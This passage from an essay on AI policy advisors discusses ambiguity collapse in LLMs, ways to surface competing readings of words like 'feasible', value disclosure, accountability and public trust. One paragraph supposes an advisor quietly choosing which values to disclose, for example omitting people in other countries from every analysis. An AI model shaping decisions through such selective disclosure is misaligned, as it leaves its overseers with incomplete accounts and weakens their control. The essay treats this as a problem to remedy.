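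Vague words can also hide value judgments. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) studies what happens when a language model settles on one meaning for a term that people can reasonably understand in several ways. In an American insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. It answered that it could, although other prompts produced the opposite answer. The reply looked like a fact about English, but the parties were arguing about which meaning to apply. An advisor that calls a plan "feasible", "fair" or "safe" can likewise make its choice of meaning look like a fact.

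Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that models ask what the user means or show several readings side by side, with a short reason for each. They also describe a method from content moderation, in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy and passes a case to people if the verdicts conflict. The minister's staff could test "feasible" in a similar way by asking whether the country could build what the Rapid plan needs, whether it could afford the plan, and whether parliament would pass it. If the answers differ, the word needs a definition.

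Defining every word has drawbacks too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful, and point out that vagueness can hold a coalition together. Unions and employers might both support a law that promises a "fair" end to coal mining because each understands the word differently. If an AI advisor forces them to agree on a definition, the law may fail. The advisor should still tell the minister about the ambiguity, but the minister may have good reasons not to resolve it in public.

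The hardest problem is that the advisor chooses which values to disclose. It could show the minister three discount rates and never mention that all three analyses ignore people in other countries. The best remedy is to let other people list the values to be tested. The ministry could ask each party in parliament, the mining unions and environmental groups for theirs, and have the advisor run the analysis for each value. Fourie and colleagues want a named person to answer for every decision that a language model contributes to, so the ministry could make one official responsible for the list. That official may be tempted to approve whatever the AI drafts, and nobody can consult people who haven't been born. Publishing the list would at least let anyone who was left out complain.

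### Effects on trust and decisions

Carrier cites surveys showing that people generally respect science but trust it less when it affects their daily lives. Many suspect that money and politics influence research on food, health and the climate. Carrier thinks advice would be more trustworthy if experts left the choice of values to others. That is plausible, but the surveys don't show whether people trust an advisor more after learning which values it used.

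Stephen John argues that openness can destroy trust. In 2009, someone leaked emails from climate scientists, and ordinary ways of handling data looked like fraud to many outsiders. Carrier replies that people lost trust because the scientists seemed to have hidden these methods until the leak exposed them. The episode can't settle the disagreement, because nobody knows how the public would have reacted if the scientists had explained their methods from the start.

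There is a little more evidence that disclosure affects people's judgments. Southwood and Lindauer's unpublished finding about explicit costs suggests that a minister who sees the Rapid plan's costs listed separately may be less likely to dismiss the plan as impossible.

A ministry could test this on its own officials by giving half of them the original one-sentence claim and the other half the full answer, then asking which plans they would study further and how much they trust the advisor. If many more officials in the second group would study the Rapid and Insulation plans, the short claim has been leading people to drop options they would otherwise have considered. If the second group also trusts the advisor less, the ministry should ask them why before going back to the shorter version.
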